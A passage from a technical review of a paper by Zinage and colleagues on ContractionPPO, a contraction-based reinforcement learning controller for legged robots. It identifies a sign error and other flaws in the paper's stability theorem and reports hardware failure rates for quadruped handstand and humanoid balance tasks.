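- the state never leaves the region explored during training.

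The first assumption is questionable for a legged robot because contact forces change abruptly when a foot touches the ground. Zinage and colleagues don't prove the last assumption, and they note that the guarantee no longer holds if the state leaves the region.

Their main theorem also contains a sign error that invalidates the certificate. Contraction requires

A_clᵀM + MA_cl + Ṁ + αM ⪯ 0,

where A_cl is the Jacobian of the closed loop. The theorem adds up upper bounds on the plant's, the policy's and the metric's contributions, but then subtracts α instead of adding it. A faster rate therefore appears easier to certify. For the unstable system ẋ = x with no control and M = 1, the printed bound is 2 − α, which is negative for α = 3, so the theorem would declare the system contracting. The actual condition is 2 + α ≤ 0, which no positive α satisfies.

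The argument still fails with the sign corrected, because every other term in the sum is a norm or a product of bounds, so the total can't be negative. The matrix measure from the earlier contraction test would avoid part of this problem, because it can be negative when the plant contracts. But a robot balancing on two legs doesn't contract without control, so the stabilising part of the policy would have to count as part of the plant, as in re-centring, and L_π would have to bound only the remainder.

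The experimental results therefore have to be judged on their own. In the main task, a four-legged Unitree Go1 robot had to hold a handstand on a moving platform without leaving a circle of radius 0.8 metres. Zinage and colleagues report these failure rates over 2,500 episodes.

| Method | Failure rate |
|---|---|
| ContractionPPO | 0% |
| RMA, which adapts to conditions during operation | 20% |
| PPO alone | 99% |
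| TumblerNet, another learned controller | 100% |
| ContractionPPO with the fixed metric M = I | 100% |

The paper's text gives different averages, but the ranking is the same: 10 per cent for ContractionPPO, 38 per cent for RMA and 89 per cent for PPO. The fixed metric M = I corresponds to the Euclidean norm, which suits few mechanical systems, so its failure suggests that learning the metric matters.

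Of the four learned controllers tested in hardware on the moving platform, only ContractionPPO kept the robot inside the circle. With ContractionPPO, the robot also held its handstand in a wind tunnel in winds of 4.8 to 9.6 metres per second, although training had included no such winds. A Booster T1 humanoid trained with the same method kept its balance on the moving platform.
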